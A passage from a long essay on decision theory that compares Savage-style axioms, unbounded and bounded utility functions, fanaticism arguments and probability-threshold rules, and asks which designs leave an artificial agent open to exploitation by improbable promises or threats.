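Another way to avoid the bound is to keep P7 and shrink the list of acts. Savage's agent ranks every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends this as harmless, because adding options to the list doesn't force the agent to change its original preferences. That is true of adding one more finite gamble, but the proof above shows that an agent with unbounded utilities over finite gambles can't extend its preferences to all acts and still satisfy the seven postulates.

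Savage's complete list of axioms can also make an agent with bounded utilities indifferent between two acts when one is better in every state. Savage treats every set of states as an event, and he requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that each state must then have a probability of zero, although together they have a probability of 1. Compare an act worth nothing in every state with an act worth 1/n in state n. The second is better in every state. But the first million states have a combined probability of zero, and the second act is worth less than a millionth in all the others, so its expected utility is less than a millionth. The same argument works for any larger number, so the second act's expected utility is zero and the agent is indifferent.

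The essay extends the result to larger sets of states using an extra axiom of set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also uses Savage's complete list of acts and events to show where dominance fails. It is therefore awkward to defend the bound by saying that Savage's system is the one that guarantees sensible preferences. The usual repair is to recognise fewer events and make probabilities add up over infinitely many of them. This restores dominance but doesn't remove the bound on utility, because the act S needs only the events of a coin-tossing game.

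### Systems that allow unbounded utilities

*Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms for an agent that has to rank only some gambles. The set of gambles it ranks must contain every mixture of any two gambles in the set, but need not contain infinite mixtures. An agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it ranks these gambles by expected utility, using a utility function that gives each of them a finite expected utility. The utilities may be unbounded, and a gamble may have infinitely many outcomes. The set can include the earlier gamble that pays 2ⁿ with probability 3/4ⁿ, because its expected utility is 3, but it can't include the St Petersburg gamble, whose expected utility is infinite.

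Wakker does something similar for Savage. He attributes the bound on utility to P1's requirement that the agent rank all acts, whereas other writers had mostly attributed it to P6 and P7. If utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite or undefined expected utility, and he knows of no sensible way to rank them all. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) had already relaxed the same requirement.

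Wakker's agent still has a complete ranking, but of a smaller set of acts. Wakker requires every act in the set to be exactly as good as some act with finitely many consequences, which excludes the St Petersburg gamble. He also requires that if an act is better than some act with finitely many consequences, it remains better when its best consequences are capped at a high enough level. Likewise, if it is worse, it must remain worse when its worst consequences are raised to a low enough floor. This second requirement stops remote prizes from counting for more than they contribute to the expected utility. With these conditions, the theory covers gambles whose utilities follow a normal distribution, which has no largest or smallest value.

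The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided the problem differently. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains their theory, in which the agent ranks propositions such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of the swim is an average over the ways it might go. If there is a 10% chance of a cramp, and the swim has a utility of −20 with a cramp and 10 without one, the swim's utility is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

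The main axiom is that when A is better than B and they cannot both be true, "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. This excludes infinite values, because if A were infinitely good and B were not, "A or B" would also be infinitely good, and so no worse than A.

Bolker and Jeffrey's theory allows unbounded utilities because it doesn't require the agent to consider arbitrarily constructed gambles. Constructing the St Petersburg gamble means choosing the probability of each prize, but in their theory each proposition has the probability the agent already gives it. Broome gives the example of a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank this gamble even though a coin toss can't affect the weather, whereas Bolker and Jeffrey's theory lets the agent leave it out.

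Their theory also casts some doubt on what it means to have unbounded utility, because the same preferences fit more than one combination of probabilities and utilities. Suppose the agent's utilities have a lower limit, on a scale where the agent's overall prospects have a utility of zero. One can then multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + cU, where U is its utility and c is a small enough positive constant, and divide its utility by the same factor. The agent's preferences stay the same, but the new utilities never exceed 1/c. With c = 0.01, a prospect with a utility of a million and a probability of one in a billion becomes one with a utility of about 100 and a probability of about one in 100,000, and the product of the two is still one in 1,000.

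So for such an agent there may be no fact about whether it cares without limit or is less sceptical of large rewards. Broome notes that this method cannot remove the unboundedness when utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The promise case fits all of these systems, because a single promise is worth a finite amount. But the systems require the agent's expectations to be finite for everything on its list. De Blanc's open-minded agents can't meet this requirement, because every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility for them, even when they consider only policies they could follow.

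### Is the bound an artefact?

Kennaway argues in the online essay *Utility need not be bounded* that the bound on utility comes from handling infinity carelessly. He compares acts to mathematical functions. Mathematicians define the area under a curve by starting with simple functions whose areas are clear and extending the definition by taking limits. They accept that some functions, such as an endless sine wave, have no area, rather than concluding that numbers must have an upper limit.

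Kennaway treats acts in the same way, starting with those that have finitely many consequences and adding others as limits of these. His axioms apply to every agent that satisfies Savage's and to some agents with unbounded utilities. He admits the St Petersburg gamble as what he calls a second-class citizen, with infinite utility, but assigns no utility to wilder gambles such as the Pasadena game.

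A critic in the discussion below the essay compared this with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The critic said that one cannot get around the theorem by excluding the elections in which one's favourite system fails. The critic also argued that some people give the Pasadena game a probability above zero and have preferences about it, and that a theory of preference should cover those preferences. Kennaway answered that Savage's system excludes even more games than his own, and that no theory can cover every preference and keep all the conditions that seem reasonable.

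In a similar exchange on *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* (MichaelStJules, 2022), a commenter complained that Savage's agent must rank even physically impossible acts. MichaelStJules replied that "physically impossible" usually means very unlikely, since we could be wrong about physics.

Kennaway seems right that Savage's theorem doesn't show that utility must be bounded, because one can reasonably reject the demand to rank every act. The critic's point matters more for an agent that has to act on its beliefs, because if it thinks it might face an excluded gamble, it still has to do something, and the axioms then give it no guidance. Kennaway's system also has a problem when it allows the St Petersburg gamble. He accepts that this gamble ties with a version in which every prize is one unit larger, so an agent that followed his ranking would have no reason to avoid a finite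 loss.

### A gamble that is better than itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a proof that does not mention utility functions, and does not even assume that preferences are complete or transitive. It shows that three conditions on preferences over lotteries are inconsistent:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of prizes, the first better than nothing, and each more than twice as good as the one before. "More than twice as good" means that the agent prefers a coin toss between nothing and the later prize to getting the earlier prize for certain.
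- Dominance over infinite mixtures: if a lottery is a mixture of infinitely many parts, replacing every part with something better makes the whole lottery better.

Suppose the prizes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. These numbers are only labels to make the proof easier to follow. We take a gamble with the chances in the second column and replace each result with the coin toss in the third.

| Result | Chance | Replace with a coin toss between |
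|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | nothing and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | nothing and 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | nothing and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | nothing and 27 |

The table continues the same way forever. Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new gamble is better than the old one. But half of the coin tosses give nothing, so the new gamble has a 1/2 chance of nothing. The chance of 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in the old gamble, so the two gambles are identical and the gamble is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

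Russell and Isaacs give an even shorter version. The St Petersburg gamble is better than each of its prizes. If someone replaces every prize with a fresh ticket for the gamble, every outcome improves, but the player still has one ticket for the same gamble.

If an agent's possible gains and losses are both unlimited, weakening dominance a little doesn't avoid the contradiction. Suppose a gamble's possible results are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives 1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16 and so on. If the agent pairs the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than nothing. But leaving the first result on its own and pairing the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on makes every pair better than nothing, so the same gamble has to be both worse and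 better than nothing.

Someone can keep unbounded utilities by disallowing infinite mixtures. Fishburn's axioms show that this is coherent, and a person who chooses among a few options at a time may never need such mixtures. Christiano doubts that the restriction is natural. For example, a child might grow up to face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. How the parents raise the child affects all of those decisions, so the parents seem to face an infinite mixture. He also thinks that our actual uncertainty about quantities such as the number of happy people is already like a St Petersburg gamble. If he is right, an agent whose utility is unbounded in such quantities faces infinite mixtures even if it declines unusual gambles.

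### Lin's wasted trip

Russell and Isaacs also show how these preferences can lead to a guaranteed loss. Lin, who values every dollar equally, could find no fair price for a St Petersburg ticket. Suppose she owns one, ticket A. Someone across town offers to swap it for ticket B and add $100. Ticket B is for the same game, played with a different coin. The trip costs $50, so swapping would leave her with ticket B and an extra $50. She prefers this to keeping ticket A, so she sets off.

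When she arrives, she learns that the game for ticket B is over and that the ticket is worth $16. The swap would now give her $116, but ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without swapping. She would have done the same whatever the result, because every possible prize is finite. She still has ticket A and has lost $50.

If Lin foresees this, she can stay at home, but she still loses money in a variation of the case. The other person will come to her, tell her the result of ticket A, and then offer ticket B in exchange for ticket A and $100, unless she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. Lin knows that she will swap once she hears the result, and she now regards that swap as a loss of $100. So she pays the $50, although she could have met the person, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

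Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any question with a finite or countably infinite list of possible answers. If option Y is at least as good as option X given each answer, then Y is at least as good as X before the agent knows the answer. If Y is also strictly better given at least one answer, then it is strictly better beforehand. With finitely many answers, this is essentially Savage's P2. Lin prefers ticket A given any result for ticket B, and ticket B given any result for ticket A. To satisfy the principle, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other.

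They think the usual arguments for the finite principle apply equally well to the infinite one. An agent that breaks either principle can end up paying to avoid information or ignoring good advice. Suppose a friend who shares Lin's beliefs and values looks up the result of ticket B, but may only tell her what to do. Whatever he finds, he will tell her to keep ticket A. She knows this in advance and still wants to swap it for B.

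Some philosophers reply that rationality makes no demands across time. On this view, Lin before the trip and Lin after it are like two players in a game who each choose sensibly but together do badly. Russell and Isaacs answer that this view would also excuse violations of the finite principle. That is a strong answer to anyone who defends expected utility by pointing to the losses of people who violate it, but it has no force against someone who doesn't accept that defence.

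Lin could also commit herself to the swap before she leaves. MichaelStJules compares her to the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert and gets a lift only if the driver can tell that he will pay on reaching town. Once in town, he would rather keep the money, so he does better if he can bind himself in advance. If agents need such commitments anyway, needing one more is hardly a decisive objection to unbounded utilities. But MichaelStJules calls commitments messy, risky and ad hoc, is not sure that they solve the problem in general, and thinks a bounded utility function is safer. Russell and Isaacs think an agent that sticks to its first plan has given up on decision theory for every choice except the choice of that plan.

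All of these losses depend on gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent that deals only in single promises has preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so nobody can lead it into a guaranteed loss this way.

Unlike continuity, the Countable Sure Thing Principle allows some infinite values. Maggie satisfies it, although she finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park. Russell and Isaacs prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies the principle exactly when the agent, like Maggie, scores outcomes on one or more levels, each with bounded utilities, and uses a lower level only to break ties on those above. There may be many levels, but there can't be an endless series of rewards each infinitely better than the last, because a gamble over all of them would be better than any reward it could give.

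Russell and Isaacs aren't sure whether to accept the principle. They discuss an example from three other philosophers, in which Methuselah prefers any chance of a longer life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, as long as that life is long enough. His preferences seem fine to Russell and Isaacs, but lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

The table shows which axioms the preferences in each case break.

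| Case | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Countable Sure Thing Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-outcome | Continuity | P6 | None, if utilities on each level are bounded |
| Divergent | Continuity, if the gamble counts as a lottery | P7 | Broken |
| Promise | None | P7, if the agent has to rank every act | Broken only if the agent has to rank infinite mixtures |

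## Agents with a bounded utility function

The HULP argument depends on utilities having no upper limit, and a designer can build an agent with bounded utilities. An agent that has to satisfy Savage's postulates over every conceivable act needs a bound anyway. But a bound that is too high leaves the agent open to exploitation, and a low one distorts its other choices.

### What a promise can buy

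Let B be the most that any outcome can be worth to the agent, on a scale where walking away is worth zero. No gamble can be worth more than B. In the promise case, the reward R is worth at most B, so the value of paying, pR − c, is at most pB − c. An agent who believes the promise with probability p will therefore pay only if the cost c is less than pB, however large a reward the stranger promises.

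The same limit applies to the other two cases. Eternal happiness is worth at most B, so a chance p of it is worth at most pB. If B is 2³⁰, or about a billion, the St Petersburg gamble is worth 31. The first 30 prizes add 1 each, and all the later ones together add 1 more, because each is worth only B.

How much a bounded agent will give up for a HULP gamble depends on the size of its bound. With a bound of B = 10⁹ and a probability of p = 10⁻⁶, pB is 1,000, so the agent still gives up anything worth less than 1,000 units of utility. If 10,000 independent strangers each ask for 900 units, it gives up 9 million in all and has a 99% chance of getting nothing back. If leaking a secret would lose the agent 10⁶ units, it refuses any stranger whom it believes with a probability below 1 in 1,000, but a more convincing stranger can still get the secret.

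A bound of 10 billion lives would be low enough for the charity treasurer to refuse the stranger. Suppose her utility rises by 1 for each life saved and levels off near that number. The stranger has a one-in-a-billion chance of being honest, so his promise is worth at most 10 lives to her, and she keeps the budget, which saves 100. Her choices between ordinary charities stay the same. However, she would consider saving a trillion people for certain hardly better than saving 10 billion.

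The utility function also needs a lower bound to limit what threats can make the agent do. If the worst possible outcome is L units worse than walking away, the agent will give in to a threat it believes with probability p only if doing so lowers its utility by less than pL.

### Rewards that add up to a limit

Many artificial agents have a bound because of the way their designers add up rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, its reward, at each time step, and learns to make the total as large as it can. Designers often limit the reward per step and discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If no single reward is above r_max, the total is at most

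r_max + γ × r_max + γ² × r_max + … = r_max / (1 − γ).

If the largest reward for one step is r_max = 1 and the discount factor is γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most r_max/(1 − γ) = 100. An agent that believes a promise with probability 10⁻⁶ will then give up less than 10⁻⁴ for it, a ten-thousandth of the largest reward for one step. Raising γ to 0.999999 raises the maximum total to a million. Without discounting, the total is unbounded because each step can add another 1, unless the task ends after a fixed number of steps.

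AIXI, the theoretical universal agent, normally has a bounded utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes its goal as a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights add up to a finite number. If there are finitely many possible rewards, this sum has an upper and a lower limit, so de Blanc's theorem about infinite expected utilities doesn't apply.

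Wyeth and Hutter also let AIXI pursue other goals, by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the agent's history, meaning its whole sequence of actions and perceptions. "Continuous" here means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility to within any margin one likes. They use this condition to prove that the agent has a best policy. It also implies a bound, because only finitely many actions and perceptions are possible at each step:

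1. Suppose utility had no upper limit. There are finitely many possible first steps, so after at least one of them the utility could still become as large as one likes.
2. The same is true of at least one second step after that, and so on. These steps make up an endless history, and at every point in it the utility could still become as large as one likes.
3. But that history has some finite utility. By continuity, every history that shares a long enough beginning with it has nearly the same utility, which contradicts step 2.

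If the agent's utility function is bounded but not continuous, the agent may have no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent gets a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Acting at step 2 yields 0.5 and acting at step 100 yields 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing.

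This reasoning applies to agents that actually maximise such a sum. Wyeth and Hutter note that frontier AI systems are trained primarily to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Knowing that such a system's training reward is bounded may therefore be of little help in predicting what it would give up for a promised payoff.

### Razdan's objections to a bound

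Razdan recommends bounding an agent's utility as an optional extra protection, but also gives three reasons for not relying on it.

One objection to a rule that all rational agents must have bounded utilities is that unbounded goals, such as making ever more paperclips, are not obviously irrational. A designer doesn't need such a rule, because agents with bounded utilities aren't irrational either, and the designer can choose which kind to build. The choice is harder if the agent must act on somebody's behalf. If it acts for a treasurer who cares equally about every life, without limit, an agent with bounded utilities will sometimes choose differently from her.

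Razdan also warns that a reward could get round the bound by extending the agent's life or its computing power, citing a 1988 paper by the economists Tyler Cowen and Jack High. A bound on utility per period gives no protection if the number of periods is unlimited and the agent simply adds them up. Suppose an agent can get at most 1 unit of utility per day, and Bostrom's mugger promises it 10¹⁸ happy days. The promise is worth up to 10¹⁸ units, and a longer promise would be worth more. If the agent instead applies a discount factor of 0.99 per day, all those days together are worth less than 100 units.

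An agent with a bounded utility function can still want to live longer. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, one action gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the agent's existence before it collects the reward. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so total utility can't exceed 2 however long the agent lives. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers safety.

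More computing power does not raise an overall bound either, as long as the agent evaluates the offer with its present utility function. That function already assigns utilities to the outcomes in which the agent has become more powerful, and none of those utilities exceeds B. Razdan seems to accept this later in the paper, recommending a bound partly because it closes loopholes of this kind.

Discounting can bound total utility, but it greatly reduces the weight given to the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, one life saved today counts for as much as about 8 × 10¹⁵ lives saved in ten years. A designer who cares about the future could instead add up the days or lives without discounting, then apply to the total a function that levels off.

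The remaining objection is that a bound is ad hoc, because it "cuts the utility function to fit the decision theory". This has some force against a philosopher who claims that human values must have a limit because that would make the mathematics easier. It has less force against an engineer, who has to choose some utility function and may reasonably prefer one that strangers can't exploit. Choosing B is still somewhat arbitrary, but so is Razdan's preferred remedy of choosing a threshold below which the agent ignores probabilities.

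A designer who is unsure what the agent should value may want it to combine several utility functions. Beckstead and Thomas show that the combined function can be unbounded even if the designer wanted a bounded one. Suppose the agent and each candidate theory of value rank gambles by expected utility, and the agent follows any ranking that all the theories share. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' functions. If one of those is unbounded, the sum normally is too. For example, suppose the agent gives a weight of only 0.1% to a theory that assigns each life a utility of 1, without limit. A promise of 10²⁰ lives that the agent believes with probability 10⁻⁶ then contributes 10¹¹ to its expected utility. To keep the agent's utility bounded, the designer has to bound the combined function and accept that the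 agent will sometimes violate a ranking that all the theories share.

### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a serious cost. They imagine somebody on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value.

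| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

- Recklessness, or fanaticism, accepts every trade and the result.
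- Timidity refuses some trade, so that a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- Intransitivity prefers each ticket to the one before, but not the last ticket to the first.

Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent must be timid, be reckless or have intransitive preferences. If an agent is never timid, some series of trades that it finds attractive takes it from a sure prize to a gamble with any positive probability of a prize, however small. If its preferences are also transitive, it prefers the last gamble to the sure prize, which makes it reckless. Beckstead and Thomas don't examine intransitivity in depth, but they aren't inclined to accept it.

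For an expected-utility maximiser, being timid amounts to having an upper limit on its utilities. Suppose y years are worth y/(y + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. This agent accepts five trades, which gives it a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. It refuses the sixth, because 100,000 years are already worth 0.999001. With 0.1% less probability, even an unlimited number of years would be worth no more than 0.999 on the same scale.

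Stopping there seems quite sensible, but the same preferences cause problems in other cases, such as McGee's chocolate bar example. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, which involves a coin flip, an agent whose utility is close enough to its upper bound accepts 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads instead of 10⁸⁰ to avoid one extra second of misery on tails.

A lower limit on utility has a similar effect. In a case from Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a coin toss gives one person a lollipop on tails and creates a large number of unhappy lives on heads. Near the lower limit, further unhappy lives barely reduce the agent's utility, so the agent may accept many more of them on heads in exchange for a second lollipop on tails.

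An upper limit on utility also doesn't stop an agent from betting on remote possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The agent must choose between an option that helps everybody now alive if the past was good and one that helps only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world's total value is already close to the limit and further help adds almost nothing, so the agent may choose the second option.

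Recklessness can also waste enormous resources. In another of their examples, our descendants are almost sure that an infinite reward is impossible. If they are fanatical, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for one instead of building a utopia, and will continue until they are completely certain it is impossible. Compared with that, some odd choices near the utility limit seem tolerable in an artificial agent, particularly if its designer can set the limit beyond the outcomes it normally deals with.

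### The case for fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism on the grounds that rejecting it is worse. Kosonen sets out one argument of this kind, which doesn't assume expected utility theory. It starts with a sure good and a gamble that offers some tiny probability of a prize:

1. The agent is uncertain how much value there is in the rest of the world, which its choice doesn't affect. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough and the prize is large enough, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure good once the agent adds the rest of the world to both. So the gamble is better when the agent takes the rest of the world into account.
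2. If the gamble were no better given any particular amount of value elsewhere, it would be no better before the agent knew the amount. So there is some amount that makes the gamble better.
3. A fixed amount of value elsewhere shouldn't affect the choice. Somebody choosing between two charities doesn't need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. So the gamble is better than the sure good, whatever is going on elsewhere.

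The conclusion holds for any sure good and any positive probability, so it is fanaticism.

Kosonen also gives a reply from the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, who says the argument's premises can't all be true. If fanaticism is true, the agent is in the same position as Lin with her two St Petersburg tickets. By stochastic dominance, which step 1 relies on, ticket B plus $50 is better than ticket A. But it is no better given any particular result for ticket B, so by the principle in step 2 it is no better before the result is known either. An agent has to give up one of the premises, and Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

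The premise in step 3 usually fails for agents with bounded utilities. Suppose an agent's utility is n/(n + 1,000,000), where n is the total number of lives saved by anyone. If nobody else has saved any lives, the agent prefers saving 100,000 people for certain (worth 0.09) to a 5% chance of saving an enormous number (worth 0.05). If others have already saved 9 million, the sure option adds only 0.001 and the gamble adds 0.005, so the agent takes the gamble.

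The paperclip utility from earlier, 1 − 1/2ⁿ, avoids this. Adding b paperclips to every outcome divides all differences in utility by 2ᵇ, so the agent's ranking of its options stays the same. But this holds only when the number of paperclips elsewhere is certain, or at least unrelated to the agent's options.

Beckstead and Thomas have a version that applies to every timid theory. Suppose that, with some probability, a distant galaxy contains so many happy lives that only 10⁻¹⁵ of the agent's range of utilities is left. The agent can either create a vast population here if that galaxy is full, or create a much smaller one in a situation that is a trillion times less likely and in which the galaxy is empty. If the smaller population is worth most of the range by itself, the agent prefers the second option because of what is in a galaxy it will never affect.

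That is a serious objection to a bounded theory of what makes the world better. A designer could avoid it in an agent with a narrow task by giving the agent a utility function that counts only, say, the paperclips made in one factory. The agent would then also ignore any harm it did outside the factory, unless the designer prevented this in some other way.

### Worse for everyone

Utilitarians often argue that one option is better than another if it gives everybody better prospects. Kosonen shows that an agent with bounded utilities violates this principle if it ranks outcomes by total well-being. It will sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for no one.

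An agent with a bounded utility function can even choose a prospect that is worse for everyone. Suppose 100 million people have a fatal disease, and the utility of saving n of them is again n/(n + 1,000,000). One drug is certain to save half of them, chosen at random. Another has a 99% chance of saving them all and a 1% chance of saving nobody. Every patient would prefer the second drug, which raises their chance of survival from 50% to 99%. The agent chooses the first, because saving 50 million people for certain has a utility of 0.9804, while a 99% chance of saving 100 million has an expected utility of 0.9802.

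Letting 50 million people die to avoid a 1% risk that nobody survives seems indefensible, even if it isn't always wrong to give up some expected lives to make sure that somebody survives. The agent makes this choice because the utility of 50 million lives is already close to its upper bound. A higher bound would fix this example, but not one with a proportionally larger population. Kosonen points out that ignoring small probabilities violates the same principle, so the violation is no reason to prefer that approach to bounding utility.

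### Small changes in ordinary probabilities

So far, the agent has mostly chosen between a sure thing and a remote chance. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real choices are rarely like this. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and one more vote raises it slightly. Someone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous reward will probably also find it fanatical to give up that good for a tiny increase in an already substantial chance.

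A general rule against fanaticism would therefore require that, for some improvement and some small probability p, the agent always prefers getting that improvement for certain to shifting a probability of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better. Tarsney proves that no agent can follow this rule if for every outcome there is a better one, the agent prefers better certain outcomes to worse ones, and its preferences never form a cycle.

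The proof constructs a series of trades. The table below shows how many times the improvement has been applied in each of three equally likely states, with p set to 1/3 to keep the table short.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one improvement in every state, then removes four in one state, a different one each time. An agent following the rule accepts each trade because it gains a sure improvement and gives up only a 1/3 chance of something much better. After three trades, it is worse off, with three improvements for certain instead of four. With a smaller p, the series is longer, but the agent still ends up worse off.

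An agent with bounded utilities that always prefers better outcomes meets Tarsney's conditions, so it must break the rule somewhere. It does so near the upper limit of its utility, where further improvements add almost nothing. Suppose humanity has a vast and happy future ahead of it, apart from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and n lives are again worth n/(n + 1,000,000). Saving 1,000 people whatever happens adds about 10⁻⁹ to the agent's expected utility, nearly all of it from the case in which everybody else dies. Lowering the risk from 1,000 in a billion to 998 in a billion adds about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the agent prefers to lower the risk.

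This is consistent with the limit of pB on what the agent will give up for a promise, because that limit is in units of utility, and an act that loses many lives may reduce utility very little. Suppose a billion people are living happily, and a stranger threatens to kill them all unless the agent hands over medicine that would save 5,000. The agent thinks there is a 10⁻⁸ chance that he can do it. If it counted every life equally, it would expect giving in to save only 10 lives, so it would refuse. With the bounded function, the expected loss from the threat is about 10⁻⁸ and the medicine is worth only 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the agent hands it over, and the bound has made it easier to exploit in this case.

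The designer can reduce this risk by choosing a function that is nearly a straight line over the situations the agent is likely to meet, like the treasurer's, and levels off only beyond them. But by Tarsney's theorem, the problem would still occur wherever the function levels off.

A bounded utility function can also become completely flat, so that, for instance, all outcomes at least as good as a trillion long and happy lives have the same utility. Razdan's example of a bounded goal, maximising human welfare "up to a feasible maximum", seems to be of this kind. Tarsney says that an agent with such a function would very nearly follow the general rule, because an improvement large enough to take every outcome to the maximum would leave nothing more to gain. But the agent wouldn't care whether things got better or worse as long as they stayed above that point, which he finds implausible as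 a view about rational choice.

Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences. An agent might start with no preference between most of the gambles in the table, and treat each choice as a commitment. After trading four sure improvements for the first gamble, and the first gamble for the second, it refuses the last trade, because it has committed itself to ranking the second gamble at least as high as the four sure improvements. This prevents a certain loss, but not a very probable one. In a series of 1,000 trades, the agent could accept 999 and would then have a 99.9% chance of being two improvements worse off than at the start.

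## Agents that ignore very small probabilities

Razdan's preferred remedy changes how the agent treats probabilities but not its utility function. The agent ignores every outcome less probable than a threshold ε, then maximises expected utility over the rest. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and the agent thinks a stranger has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being honest, it keeps its secret no matter what he promises.

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities is nearly as old as the St Petersburg gamble. According to the essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon argued that people may disregard a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. He noted that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within 24 hours, although mortality tables give odds of only 10,189 to 1 against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that how people react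 to risk doesn't show how they ought to react.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that an agent should discount very small probabilities to zero, regardless of the utilities. His reason is that in some situations an expected-utility maximiser will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

### Rationally negligible probabilities

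Razdan takes the rule from Nicholas J. J. Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). Smith holds that for any lottery an agent faces, there is some ε above zero such that the agent need not consider outcomes less probable than ε. He argues that no practical norm can demand infinite precision. Under decision theory, agents should ignore outcomes of probability zero, and in his view an agent that also ignores outcomes with probabilities very close to zero follows that norm closely enough.

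In the St Petersburg gamble, the prize for n tosses has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, which is above 10⁻¹⁰ only for n up to 33. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰, the agent therefore counts only the first 33 prizes. Each adds 1 to the expected utility, so the gamble is worth 33. (Smith also scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, but here this changes the result by less than a millionth.) With Buffon's threshold, the gamble is worth 13.

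Smith mainly wanted to address the Pasadena game, whose terms add up to different totals depending on their order. Truncation leaves only 33 terms, which add up to about 0.71 in any order.

A probability threshold gives each gamble with finite prizes a finite value, but it doesn't limit how large that value can be. If the St Petersburg gamble pays 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the terms left after truncation are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2³³, and the gamble is worth their sum, 2³⁴ − 2, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁰. If it pays 8ⁿ, it is worth about 10²⁰.

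The philosopher Lara Buchak gives small probabilities less weight instead of ignoring them, for example by squaring them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, a 1/8 chance of winning 8 contributes 8/64. The St Petersburg terms become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. But with prizes of 4ⁿ every term is 1 again and the sum is infinite, so Buchak also needs a threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

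Smith says only that an agent *need not* consider the improbable outcomes. As the encyclopedia's entry points out, an agent could accept his principle and still pay a fortune for the St Petersburg gamble without being irrational. A designer can get around this by building an agent to ignore whatever it is allowed to ignore. The bigger problem for the designer is that the principle doesn't specify how large ε should be.

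### Offers that get past the threshold

Razdan claims that HULP offers cannot exploit an agent with a threshold, because the agent ignores any promise with a probability below ε. But the agent still considers a promise with a probability above ε, such as 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If leaking the secret would lose the agent 10⁶ units of utility, a promise of more than 5 × 10¹⁵ units is enough to make it leak the secret. If the loss were 10²⁰ units, the promise would have to exceed 5 × 10²⁹.

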